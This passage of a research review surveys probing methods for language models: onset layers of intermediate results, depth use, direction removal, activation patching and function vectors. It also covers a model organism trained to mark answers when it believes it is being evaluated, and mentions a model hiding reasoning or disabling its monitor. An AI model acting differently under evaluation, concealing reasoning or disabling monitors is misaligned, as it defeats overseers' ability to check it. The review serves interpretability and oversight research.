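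Establishing whether a model still computes something but suppresses the result is harder. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) trained new probes after each round of post-training and pushed the activations along the probes' directions, but this did not change the models' behaviour. Those directions were almost at right angles to the ones along which the activations varied with the target, so the lack of effect doesn't show that the computation was gone.

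Järviniemi had suggested replacing his artificial rule with a more natural case, such as a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built such a model from Qwen3.5-27B in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained it to put § in its answer when it believed it was being evaluated, and not to mention evaluation in its written reasoning. With a system prompt that reminded the model of its supposed identity, § appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and in 14.8% of answers to prompts from real users.

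Donnelly and colleagues used the symbol as a label for each prompt and tested whether ten linear probes could predict it from earlier activations. None did so reliably. Unlike Järviniemi, they derived their probes from the base model without using the labels, because a real overseer wouldn't have any. The information may still have been linearly readable along a direction that a probe trained on the symbol could have found.

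### A better test

Järviniemi thought in retrospect that he should have used made-up features, such as random ID numbers, instead of biographical facts. Llama 3 already treats men and women, or students and professors, differently in ways unrelated to the rule, and this makes the baseline messy. Any regular response to made-up features would have to come from the fine-tuning.

The rule should also be deeper. Suppose each of 60 invented words stands for a different rearrangement in A₅, and each prompt contains a random series of 16 words. The model must write "surprise" if the final order of the five objects is one of 30 chosen in advance. A probe that ignored even one of the 16 words would be right exactly half the time, because the missing rearrangement would make all 60 results equally likely, so it could not rely on a partial clue like gender in the tree. Sixteen rearrangements are about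 twice as many as He and colleagues' two-layer networks could handle, so success would suggest that the model had used more than two layers.

The test examples would also be new in a stronger sense. The original rule depends on seven yes-or-no facts, which have only 128 combinations. Each probe was trained on 1,000 examples, an average of about eight per combination, so the 500 test examples mostly repeated combinations from training with different topics. There are about 3 × 10²⁸ possible 16-word series, so practically every test prompt would contain a series that neither the model nor the probe had been trained on.

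The hardest part would be teaching the model the rule, because Järviniemi couldn't get Llama 3 to follow even somewhat more complicated trees. An experimenter could start with two or three words and lengthen the series as the model improved. If it stopped improving at six words, the experiment could still use six, but a successful probe would demonstrate less serial work than it would with a longer series.

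## Whether intermediate results become readable in the order they are needed

A probe for the final answer can show that the layers below it were enough to produce the answer. Probes for intermediate results can also show something about how the model reached it. Because information only moves up through the layers in a forward pass, a model that solves a problem step by step must finish each step at a lower layer than the steps that depend on it. If the intermediate results are linearly readable, they should become readable in the order they are needed. Problems with more steps should also take more layers.

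Suppose a prompt lists one-way links between numbered points, including 3 → 11, 11 → 6, 6 → 2 and 2 → 9, and asks which point lies four links after 3. At every layer, we can train one probe for the first point on the route, another for the second, and so on. The onset layer of a result is the first layer at which its probe exceeds a chosen accuracy. If the model follows one link at a time, 11 should have the lowest onset layer, followed by 6, 2 and 9.

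Shortcuts would produce other patterns. A model that had memorised the answer could produce 9 without computing any of the points in between. A parallel method that doubles the length of the known route in each round would find 11, then 6, then 9, skipping 2. If the links form a closed loop of 16 points, 12 links forward lead to the same point as four links backward, so a model that took the shorter route would make the points behind the start readable.

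If probes don't find an intermediate result, that doesn't prove the model took a shortcut. The model may hold the result at a token that wasn't probed, or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

### Planning the solution to a maths problem

In an early and influential test of this kind, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024, *Physics of Language Models*) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on synthetic school maths problems. Each problem defined many quantities in terms of each other, in random order, and the model had to find one of them. The models wrote out their solutions, and those in the training data included only the quantities needed for the answer. For example, if X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, the solution for Y computes X and Y but not E.

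The models learned to almost always leave out unnecessary quantities. To do this, a model has to trace the dependencies back from the question before it writes the first calculation. Ye and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict, before the solution began, whether a given quantity was necessary. The probes were right 99.6% of the time on problems with 21 operations, the maximum in the harder training set, and 95.5% on problems with 32.

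The researchers used a modified form of linear probing. To probe for a quantity, they added its name after the problem and read the activations at the end of the name. The models had never seen this kind of input, so the researchers also trained a small rank-8 change to the input embeddings, which can shift them in only eight independent directions. This change comes before the first layer, so every layer can process its effects. Training could therefore have led the layers to compute the quantity after reading the name, even if the model hadn't computed it before.

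Ye and colleagues got much lower accuracy when they ran the same procedure on an untrained network, so the success depended on what the model had learned. This control can't show whether the model had already computed its plan when it reached the name.

The models' mistakes are better evidence of a plan. On some unusual questions, the models wrote out calculations that the answer didn't require. For the harder problems, the probes correctly classified about 90% or more of all quantities as necessary or unnecessary, but only 17% to 25% of the unnecessary ones that the model went on to compute. The probes had usually misclassified those as necessary before the model wrote anything.

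Ye and colleagues tested the order of the steps by grouping the necessary quantities by their distance from the question. A quantity is at distance 1 if the requested one depends on it directly, at distance 2 if one quantity lies between them, and so on up to 8. In a 20-layer model, probes at the lower layers were accurate mainly for quantities close to the question, and accuracy on distant ones rose only at higher layers. The model would produce this pattern if it traced the dependencies back one link at a time. The trainable input change is less of a problem here, because a probe at layer 5 can use only the first five layers however the input is changed.

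The researchers also compared deep, narrow models with shallow, wide ones. The 4-layer model below has about twice as many parameters as either of the others.

| Layers | Activations per token | Average accuracy on all tests | Accuracy on 32-operation problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,920 | 68.6% | 27.3% |
| 8 | 960 | 90.3% | 82.2% |
| 20 | 576 | 94.0% | 87.4% |

Depth mattered more than width, but most of the improvement came between 4 and 8 layers. If each link took its own layer, we might expect larger gains from the next 12 layers. Ye and colleagues warned that t steps of tracing need not take t layers, because one layer may carry out several steps, though less accurately. They also pointed out that a model would need less depth if the backward tracing were written out in its training solutions.

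### Following links around a loop

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) used a task in which every intermediate result has a single correct value. Each prompt listed, in shuffled order, the links of a closed loop of 16 points and asked for the point reached after a given number of links, up to 15. They trained an ordinary transformer with 32 different layers and a looped one that runs the same four layers eight times, so both apply 32 layers in each forward pass. Neither model received any training signal about the intermediate points.

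The researchers trained linear probes at every layer to predict each successive point on the route, using 4,000 prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing. The probes read the token just before the answer. The researchers counted a point as readable when its probe was at least 50 percentage points more accurate than one trained on shuffled labels. On an untrained looped model, accuracy stayed within 0.8 percentage points of chance (one in 16).

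On questions with four links, the looped model matched the step-by-step prediction. Successive points became readable a few layers apart and in the right order, and the answer was readable by layer 16. The researchers call this pattern a staircase.

The ordinary transformer was harder to train than the looped model. It failed in all five runs at the learning rate that had worked in every run of the looped model. At a lower rate it succeeded in four, but without a staircase. In the run that Sesodia and colleagues describe in most detail, no point beyond the start was readable in the first 25 layers, and all three intermediate points and the answer became readable between layers 26 and 30.

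Five layers might be enough to follow four links one after another, which would explain this late burst. Alternatively, earlier layers may have done much of the computation at other tokens, and the last layers may only have gathered the results at the probed token. Doubling alone wouldn't explain the pattern, because it would skip the third point, which did become readable. An experimenter who tested only for the answer at layer 30 would have found the same result in both models and missed the difference between them.

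The ordinary transformer did develop a staircase when the researchers also trained it to predict the text from layers 8, 16 and 24, although the steps were uneven and only two of five runs solved the task. So having 32 different layers does not always produce the late burst.

A looped model doesn't always follow one link per round, either. Sesodia and colleagues trained versions with different numbers of rounds and looked at questions with eight links:

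- With 16 rounds of two layers, two of the three runs they examined followed about one link per round and finished by round 12. In the third, the answer was readable by round 10, but the second to seventh points never were.
- With eight rounds of four layers, the model took about two rounds for the first link and later followed two links in one round.
- With four rounds of eight layers, it followed several links per round.

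The number of layers between two onsets can't be converted into a number of serial steps by a fixed rule, because on the same task the model followed either one link per round or several, depending on how many rounds it had during training.

On a question with 12 links, the version with 16 rounds made all 12 forward steps readable in turn, even though the backward shortcut would have needed only four steps. This is unusually direct evidence that a model used the long method when a shorter one was available.

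To test whether the model relied on the readable points, Sesodia and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt to another. Both prompts described the same loop but started from different points. They ran the second prompt for a few rounds, copied its activations at the token before the answer and at the first digit of the answer into the computation for the first prompt, and let the remaining rounds finish. If the model continues from whatever state it holds, it should then give the second prompt's answer. In two of three runs, it always did so when the activations were copied after the second round or later, and in the third run, only from the sixth round.

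The result shows that the copied activations control the answer. It is weaker evidence that the model continues from the current point, because activations copied early in the computation may still contain the starting point, and the model could begin again from there. A stricter test used two prompts with the same starting point but different loops. A model that continued from the current point would follow the first few links on one loop and the rest on the other. This happened in only one of five runs of the model with eight rounds, and in none of the runs with 16 rounds.

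### Chains that forget their beginning

A latent-reasoning model can run for several rounds, which gives it more depth for intermediate steps. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a three-layer transformer trained with a method called CODI. The model learns both to write out its reasoning and to replace the written reasoning with six rounds of activations. Training pushes the activations just before the answer to be similar in both cases.

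The task was to update a running value. The model starts with the first of several numbers, multiplies it by the second, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. It then does the same with the result and the third number, and so on. With the numbers 6, 9 and 4, the first step gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5, and the second gives 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. Liang and Pan call the intermediate value, here 5, the bridge state.

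Linear probes could read the bridge state after the second layer at the marker that opens the latent rounds, and it stayed readable through all six rounds. The first step was therefore complete before the latent rounds began, and the rounds mainly preserved its result. The last number became readable only at the token where the model gives its answer, so the model apparently took it directly from the prompt and did the second step there.

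With three steps, both intermediate values were readable. With four to 31 steps, the probes reliably found only the last one or two. Varying the number of latent rounds from one to 20 didn't produce a longer chain of readable values.

This looks like a shortcut, which the arithmetic allows. If we multiply any number by 10 and divide by 50, the remainder can only be 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, so most of the information about the earlier value is lost. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50 and lose some information this way. Once the product of the most recent multipliers is divisible by 50, nothing before them affects the answer. With random numbers, this takes about ten multipliers on average, and in roughly 99% of 31-step problems the first number doesn't affect the answer. A model can therefore do well by relying mainly on the numbers at the end of the list.

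Liang and Pan tested this explanation by changing the divisor. With a prime such as 41, no multiplier from 1 to 40 loses any information, so every number in the list still affects the answer. Accuracy then fell sharply, and even the last intermediate value was no longer readable during the latent rounds. They found the same contrast in a task without arithmetic, where random rules change a system's state and the experimenter controls how many rules merge different states.

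The model probably fails on the prime version because it didn't learn a method that was possible in principle, not because the task needs more serial steps than the model has. He and colleagues prove that for a truly serial task, no training method can compress the reasoning into a few latent steps as the inputs get longer. That limit doesn't apply to updating a running value, even with a prime divisor, because the final value is a sum of products and a shallow circuit can compute all the products at once.

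### Steps that wait for the written reasoning

In an ordinary language model, intermediate results may become readable in order along the text instead of along the layers. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, looked for where each value in a small arithmetic problem becomes readable. One problem type has the form A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2, and asks for A. Three worked examples showed the model how to write out its reasoning. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every token, layer and variable on 10,000 problems and tested the probes on 2,000. No sum or difference in the test problems appeared in the training problems.

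These are the best accuracies at any layer for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model:

| Variable | Calculations needed | Before the written reasoning | During the written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

Guessing evenly among the ten digits would give 10%, so before the model wrote anything, the result of a single calculation was partly readable, while the results of two or three calculations were barely readable. During the written reasoning, the probes reached 90% accuracy first for C, then for B and then for A, each within the equation where the model writes that value. All nine models in the study showed the same pattern on a two-step problem, with accuracy on the final answer between 18% and 26% before the reasoning and at least 93% during it. Activation patching also indicated that the answer depended much more on the written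 steps than on the activations at the original problem.

Kudo and colleagues included one type of problem with an irrelevant variable. Its value took a single calculation, but the probes for it did not exceed 44% accuracy at any token or layer. So the models didn't compute every value they could, and a result became clearly readable only if the solution needed it.

The worked examples had taught these models to write every step, so they didn't need to compute the answer early. The experiment therefore doesn't show that they can't do two calculations in one pass. Fine-tuning could cause a similar problem in the refusal experiment. If the model learns to solve problems by writing out its reasoning, and then learns to refuse before writing any, the intermediate results may never have been available at the probed token.

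Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested models that had to act without writing any reasoning. Each of three open models played a simple game repeatedly against an opponent of one of two types. Linear probes on the middle layers had to identify the type just before the model chose its action. There were three versions of the task:

1. The two types choose their actions with different frequencies, which the prompt states. The model has to estimate the opponent's frequencies from past rounds and find the closer match.
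2. The rounds are either blue or red, and each type has different frequencies for each colour, so the model has to keep two estimates.
3. The types differ only in their payoffs. The model first has to work out how often each type would choose each action in equilibrium, then compare this with past rounds.

The researchers call these one, two and three reasoning hops. With the larger models, the probes were right more than 75% of the time at one hop but less than 65% at two. At three hops, accuracy stayed about the same or fell further, in some cases almost to chance. A linear classifier trained on the raw game information, without the model, was near chance at identifying the opponent's type, so the success at one hop depended on the model's processing.

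The decline is consistent with models running out of serial steps, but the versions differ in more than their number of steps, because working out an equilibrium is harder than estimating a frequency. The larger models also chose the best action more often at three hops than at one. They may have chosen their actions directly from the past rounds and the payoffs without identifying the opponent's type, in which case its absence from the activations is weak evidence about how far they could reason.

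Results for stronger models point to a similar limit. Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, report that standard transformers, including frontier models, can perform only a few serial steps without writing them down, but more if training also supervises the steps.

These comparisons depend on what the experimenter counts as answering without reasoning. Experimenters often limit the length of the answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) points out that an answer of m tokens still takes m forward passes, so a short limit stops the model from writing out its working but doesn't restrict it to a single pass. Requiring a one-token answer avoids this problem.

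### Whether harder problems use more layers

The second part of the prediction, that problems with more steps should use more layers, has had less support in large pre-trained models. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested it mainly on Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time for the earlier part of a text and measured how much this changed the computation at later tokens. If eₗ is the effect of skipping layer l, their depth score is

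d = Σₗ l · eₗ / Σₗ eₗ,

which is the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect. If only layers 10 and 30 mattered, and mattered equally, the score would be 20. A model that used later layers for harder problems would have a higher score on them.

The score didn't rise with the number of hops in a set of multi-hop factual questions, or with the difficulty level in a set of competition maths problems. Each level had 20 examples. Layers in the second half of the model had very little effect on later tokens and mostly adjusted the next-token probabilities.

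Csordás and colleagues also looked for signs of serial order in individual problems. A model that calculates from left to right shouldn't need the last numbers until late in the computation. To test this, they erased the information at one token and one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 8B and measured how long the model used it. In an arithmetic example, all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the network, and the model didn't use later parts of the calculation for any longer than earlier parts. They concluded that the model was not building later results on earlier ones.

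However, the measurements do not rule out such steps. A score that averages over many answer tokens may hide a serial computation that happens at only one of them. The answers to the maths problems were also several tokens long, so the model could spread the work over several passes. Simple arithmetic is a weak test because a network can add several numbers at once.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the comparison to Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, on everyday language, school maths and advanced competition maths. One of their measures is the layer at which the network switches from mostly removing features from the residual stream to mostly strengthening them. In the 64-layer model, this was layer 43 for everyday language and layer 46 for both kinds of maths. Versions of the models trained for long written reasoning showed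 no clear increase in depth, which suggests they improved by writing more rather than computing more in each pass. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures are unstable. For one small model, the change occurred by another measure at layer 20 for everyday language, layer 1 for school maths and layer 24 for competition maths.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoided several of these problems by using short family stories with one-word answers. In a typical story, Stella is Kenneth's wife, Gregory is her son, Jim is Gregory's son, and Adrian and Juan are Jim's brothers. The model has to complete a sentence about how Juan is related to Kenneth. The stories had between 2 and 10 relationships, with 100 test stories for each length. The researchers used the logit lens to read each layer's scores for the next word.

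In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the correct answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. In most of the smaller models, which had poor accuracy, it began to emerge at the same layer regardless of chain length. The link between depth and difficulty became clearer after fine-tuning on the task, especially when the researchers let the models lose their general language ability. Csordás and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch on maths used more layers for later steps, but fine-tuning a Llama model mostly did not have this effect.

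These results fit together reasonably well if training on a suitable task can make a model use its layers serially, and ordinary pre-training does so only weakly. The number of relationships is also an imperfect measure of how many steps a family story needs. In the example, the first link stays in the same generation, two links go down one generation each, and the brothers add no generations. Juan is male and two generations below Kenneth, so he is a grandson. A model can work this out by counting generations in parallel. Order matters for some distinctions, since a brother's son is a nephew but a son's brother is a son, but a ten-link story may still need far fewer than ten serial steps.

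The logit lens may also miss early results. It applies the model's output step to the activations, so it finds an answer only once they are close to the format the last layer needs. In Curth and colleagues' models, family words became readable with the logit lens only about two-thirds of the way up. A trained linear probe might have found the answer, or the intermediate relationships, several layers earlier.

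### What onset layers add to an accuracy score

If a linear probe reads the answer perfectly at the top of a 32-layer network, this alone shows only that 32 layers and a weighted sum were enough. If the answer was already readable at layer 16, as in the looped model, then 16 layers were enough. This is an upper limit on the depth the computation needed, while the proposer's inequality gives a lower limit.

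The intermediate results also provide some evidence about the lower limit. If four results become readable one after another, the simplest explanation is that the network went through at least four stages. This inference doesn't require a proof of the problem's minimum depth, but it is weaker than such a proof, because a network could compute each result separately and take more layers for the more distant ones. The results would then become readable in the right order even if none contributed to the next.

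The onset of a result, meaning the first layer where a probe can read it, can depend on the model's depth and the accuracy threshold. When Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps between the activations of a small Qwen model and a larger one, layers at the same relative height matched best. The larger model seemed to spread similar computations over more layers. A result that appears at layer 24 of one model and layer 12 of another may therefore have taken the same number of steps in both. If a probe's accuracy climbs slowly from 40% to 95% over ten layers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% can move the onset by most of those layers.

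In the refusal experiment, onset layers would be most useful if the probe for the answer stopped working. The invented words that stand for rearrangements of five objects are better suited to this than the knapsack problem, which can be solved in many ways and so has no fixed set of intermediate results to look for. An experimenter could train probes for the order of the objects after four, eight, 12 and all 16 words. If the orders after four and eight words were still readable after refusal training but the later ones were not, the model would probably be starting the computation without finishing it.

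The same task can distinguish a step-by-step method from one that combines words in pairs. A model that works through the words from left to right needs the combined effect of words 1 to 7 at some point, but never the effect of words 5 to 8 on their own. The reverse is true of a model that combines neighbouring words in pairs and then joins the pairs. With random words, neither effect gives information about the other, so a probe for one can't succeed by reading the other.

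## Whether the model uses the answer that the probe reads

A probe may find the answer, and every intermediate result in the right order, even if the model does nothing with them. On one view, a network has solved a problem only if the result affects what it does next, so an answer that no later layer uses is a by-product, perhaps like the XOR of "Alice" and "not". The proposer's argument doesn't need this condition, because in the ten-layer example the network has done nine layers of work whether or not any part of it does the tenth.

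Whether it matters that the model uses the answer depends on the purpose of the probe. To explain or correct a model's behaviour, we need to know which activations cause it. To oversee a model that may conceal its reasoning, we also need to know what it has worked out but not acted on. If a model finds a way to disable its monitor and then writes a harmless reply, the overseer should still care, because a different prompt or a little more training might lead the model to act on what it found.

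Testing whether the model uses the solution can't settle the refusal experiment by itself. The apology doesn't depend on the solution, so deleting the solution from the activations wouldn't change the apology, even if the model had solved every problem. The same is true of the refused medians in *An experiment on hidden cognition*. But an experimenter could run the test before the refusal training to see whether the probe reads something the model relies on when it answers, then check whether the same quantity is still there after the training.

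### Removing a direction and swapping activations

Researchers usually test for use in one of two ways. To remove what a linear probe reads, they

1. train the probe at some layer and scale its weights to a vector ŵ of length 1,
2. run the model up to that layer and subtract the part of the activations h that lies along ŵ, which gives h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ,
3. let the remaining layers run on h′ and measure how much the model's accuracy falls,
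4. repeat this with random directions, since any deletion may do some damage.

For example, if h = (5, 5) and ŵ = (0.6, 0.8), then h · ŵ = 7. Subtracting 7ŵ = (4.2, 5.6) from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), for which the probe's weighted sum is zero. Doing the same for every input makes the sum zero each time, so the old probe can no longer tell the inputs apart.

The other test is activation patching, which Sesodia and colleagues used on looped transformers. The researcher copies the activations at some layer and token from a run on one input into a run on a second input with a different answer. If s is the model's score for the first input's answer, the effect of the swap is

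(s after the swap − s on the second input) / (s on the first input − s on the second input).

The swap's score is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if the model responds as it did to the first input. A swap tests whether the copied activations are enough to determine the answer. This differs from removal, which tests whether the model needs what was removed.

### Directions that leave the answer readable

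Removal has a flaw that one extra probe can reveal. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small networks on three tasks in which the model must give an answer after every token:

- Parity: the input is a string of 0s and 1s, and the model reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd.
- S₃: each token either swaps two of three objects or rotates all three, and the model reports which of the six possible orders they are in.
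- Dyck: the input is a string of brackets of two kinds, and the model reports how many are currently open, up to ten.

The networks had four layers and 128 activations per token. Some were transformers, and others were recurrent designs such as Mamba, which carries a running state along the text instead of using attention.

Removing the probe's direction from the activations didn't remove the information the probe had read. When Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations, it did as well as the old one. Probe accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points in 58 of 60 trained networks, and for a transformer on Dyck it was 100% before and after. The models themselves lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy above chance on parity and S₃, while on Dyck the loss could be close to a third. Because the information was still in the activations, these losses, small or large, don't show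 whether the models needed it.

Suppose a layer stores a yes-or-no answer y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second copy. If later layers use only the first copy, the model fails even though the layer still contains the answer. The model works as before if they use the second copy, even though it depends on the answer.

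Jiang therefore used iterative nullspace projection, a more thorough method from earlier work. It removes the probe's direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance or the number of removed directions reaches a limit, here 100. The table gives averages over four training runs. Losses are shares of the accuracy above chance, so a fall from 100% to 75% on parity, where chance is 50%, is a loss of 50%.

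| Task and network | Directions removed, of 128 | New probe's accuracy afterwards (chance) | Loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 66% (50%) | 95% | 0.1% |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 51% (50%) | 46% | 0% |
| S₃, transformer | 96 | 19% (17%) | 97% | 4% |
| S₃, Mamba | 97 | 22% (17%) | 97% | 1% |
| Dyck, transformer | 100 | 31% (9%) | 93% | 59% |
| Dyck, Mamba | 100 | 45% (9%) | 70% | 31% |

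The parity result for transformers shows how redundantly a network can store one bit. Deleting 96 random directions out of 128 did almost no harm, while deleting the 96 that probes had found eliminated nearly all of the performance. On Dyck, deleting even 100 random directions is destructive, so deleting fewer is more informative. The transformers lost 83% when 32 probe-found directions were deleted, compared with 4% for 32 random ones.

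The large losses on parity and S₃ are weaker evidence that the model uses the answer than they appear, because they come from the last layer. Apart from any final normalisation, only the model's output step follows that layer, and this step is itself a linear readout. If no linear probe can find the answer there, the output step will normally fail too. The Dyck result for transformers is better evidence of use inside the network, because Jiang made that cut after the first layer and three more layers followed.

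In one Mamba run on parity, removing 23 directions reduced newly trained probes to chance accuracy but did not hurt the model's performance. The model must have used a nonlinear form of the answer. Normalisation, which divides the activations by a measure of their size, might explain this. Suppose the activations are (1, 1) or (1, −1) when the answer is "even" and (1, 3) or (1, −3) when it is "odd". No single threshold on a weighted sum separates the two answers. After division by the vector's length, the first number is 0.71 for "even" and 0.32 for "odd", so a linear output step can easily tell them apart.

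The choice of test matters just as much in a larger network. Jiang fine-tuned a pre-trained Mamba model with 24 layers on parity. Removing the probe's direction at the last layer reduced performance by 0.02%. Removing about 255 of the 768 directions at one of the last two layers reduced it by 89%, compared with about 1% for random directions. Replacing the activations just before the last layer with those from another input produced 97.5% of the full effect. Someone who ran only the first test would have concluded that the model did not use the answer.

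The layer where a probe is most accurate can also be one where the model makes little use of what the probe reads. When the same architecture counted open brackets, the probe was most accurate at the last layer. Removing the probe's direction there lowered the model's performance by less than 1%, compared with 46% four layers earlier.

### Sudoku and mazes

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is a small network, with 27 million parameters, that works on a puzzle in rounds without generating intermediate text. It keeps a low-level and a high-level state vector for each cell of the puzzle and reads its answer from the high-level one. Each round makes four low-level updates and two high-level ones, and each update passes through four transformer layers, for a total of 24 layers per round and 384 over the full 16 rounds.

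Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, trained linear probes on both states while the model solved very hard sudokus and 30-by-30 mazes. The probes had to judge the model's current answer:

| What the probe predicts | High-level state, first round → last | Low-level state, first round → last |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku: this cell's digit is correct | 71.3% → 82.5% | 67.7% → 83.3% |
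| Sudoku: this digit is repeated in its row | 74.1% → 88.3% | 71.4% → 88.2% |
| Maze: the path connects start and goal | 78.6% → 94.5% | 61.2% → 92.3% |
| Maze: the path is valid | 84.6% → 95.7% | 68.3% → 92.1% |

Some of this rise comes from the model's own improvement. By the last round, the model fills in about 82% of sudoku cells correctly, so a probe that always predicted "correct" would score about 82%. It also draws a valid path in about 92% of mazes, so the validity probes do little or no better than always predicting "valid".

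On the sudokus, nonlinear probes with two hidden layers scored on average less than one percentage point higher than linear probes. On the mazes, they scored up to 17.4 points higher when reading the low-level state, mostly on whether the path connected start and goal. The linear probes in that comparison must have been less accurate than those in the table, because 92.3% plus 17.4 points would exceed 100%. The state may encode the connection nonlinearly, or the nonlinear probe may have computed part of it. The model's next update has four layers, so by the architectural bottleneck principle a linear probe may underestimate what that update can extract.

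Rodrigues and Kang concluded that the model's computation doesn't depend on the linear probes' directions, because removing them had about as little effect as removing random ones. But they removed one direction at a time and don't report training new probes afterwards. Their data suggest that other directions carried the same information. When they trained the sudoku probes five times, the directions for the same target had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.71, where 1 would mean identical. So the small effects don't settle whether the model uses these quantities.

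Changing a whole state had much larger effects. On sudokus, replacing the high-level state with one from another puzzle at step 4 lowered cell accuracy by 60.6 points, and the model's answer moved towards the other puzzle's digits. Replacing the low-level state at that step lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points.

On mazes, setting the low-level state to zero at any single step reduced the share of valid paths by at most 4.5 points, but replacing it with the state from another maze reduced the share by 43 to 56 points from step 4 onwards. A likely reason is that the model receives the puzzle again at every low-level update, so it can rebuild a state that was set to zero, whereas a state from another maze gives it wrong information. A model may therefore use a result and still perform well without it.

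Freezing the model's high-level state is another way to measure how much of the available depth it uses. When Rodrigues and Kang froze the state from step 1 onwards, sudoku accuracy fell by 9.1 points. Freezing it from step 4 reduced accuracy by only 2.0 points. On mazes, freezing made little difference, since the share of valid paths had already risen from 25% to 89% after one further round. The model could run through 384 layers on both tasks, but it needed only a small part of them for the mazes.

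### A direction that changes behaviour without containing the answer

The reverse can also happen. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which make a language model perform a task without examples in the prompt. Nadaf computed each vector by averaging the last-token activations over 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracting the average over 15 prompts without them, then added a multiple of it to the activations on new prompts. The study covered 12 tasks, such as forming plurals and naming capitals, on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

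Nadaf counted steering as successful if more than 10% of the answers were right. For comparison, he applied the logit lens to each layer without the steering vector. He counted the answer as readable if the correct next token ranked in the top ten for more than 10% of prompts. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 passed both tests. Ten passed only the steering test, three passed only the logit lens test, and one passed neither.

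In the most striking case, Llama 3.1 8B named the right capital for 8% of countries without a function vector and 88% with the best one added at layer 4. Yet the logit lens found the capital for at most 5.6% of countries at any layer.

The vector is the same for every country, so it can't contain "Paris" or "Tokyo". It evidently sets the task, and the later layers produce the answer. This explains how a direction can control a computation without containing its result. The comparison is weaker evidence that the model contains answers no readout can detect, because the lens readings came from runs without the vector, in which the model usually failed to name the capital. The lens also scored only the next token, whereas a steered answer could be up to five tokens long and counted as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in it.

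Nadaf's nonlinear probes did better than the lens, reading the answer in five of these ten cases. Three of the other five concerned the colours of objects. In those three, the probes put the right colour among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time, but so did control probes trained on shuffled labels, because there were only about eight colours to choose from. This measure could hardly have detected information about colour even if the model had it. Nadaf didn't train linear probes, which might also have succeeded in some of the ten cases.

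So in the refusal experiment, steering a refusing model into giving the answer wouldn't show that the model had already computed it, because the added vector might have started the computation.

### Shortcuts that the model uses

None of Jiang's tasks requires much serial work. The number of open brackets is the number of opening brackets minus closing ones, so a network can find it by counting. It can find parity by counting too. Rearrangements of three objects lack the structure that makes A₅ hard, so a circuit of fixed depth can combine any number of them.

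An experimenter might use the bracket task to test whether a model keeps track of nested structure, because a model has to remember the order of the open brackets to know which kind must close next. Jiang trained some networks to report how many brackets were open and others to report the kind of the innermost open one, then probed both groups for the kind. The test examples were matched so that counting brackets would give exactly 50% accuracy. At the last layer, probes scored 100% on the networks trained to report the kind. On the networks trained to report the number, probes scored 54% for transformers and 50% for Mamba.

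The second group had solved its task without keeping track of the structure. Removal and swapping nevertheless both gave positive results for the number of open brackets, because the networks really did use it. (In larger pre-trained models, the difference between the two groups disappeared when Jiang compared them at equal accuracy on their own tasks.)

A knapsack model that packs items by value per kilogram would also pass these tests. Deleting these ratios would ruin its answers, and swapping them between problems would change which items it packed. These results would show that the ratios cause the answers, but not that the model searched for the best selection.

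A depth count can make a swap more informative. Copied activations may contain only the facts of the first problem, leaving the later layers to solve it, but this is less likely when fewer layers remain. Suppose a model combines 30 random rearrangements from A₅, and the experimenter copies the activations at the final token just before the last layer. If the model then gives the first problem's answer, one layer had to produce it from what was copied. He and colleagues' two-layer networks failed beyond about eight rearrangements, so the copied activations almost certainly already held most of the solution. The same swap would be much weaker evidence with parity or bracket depth, because a single layer can do the counting.
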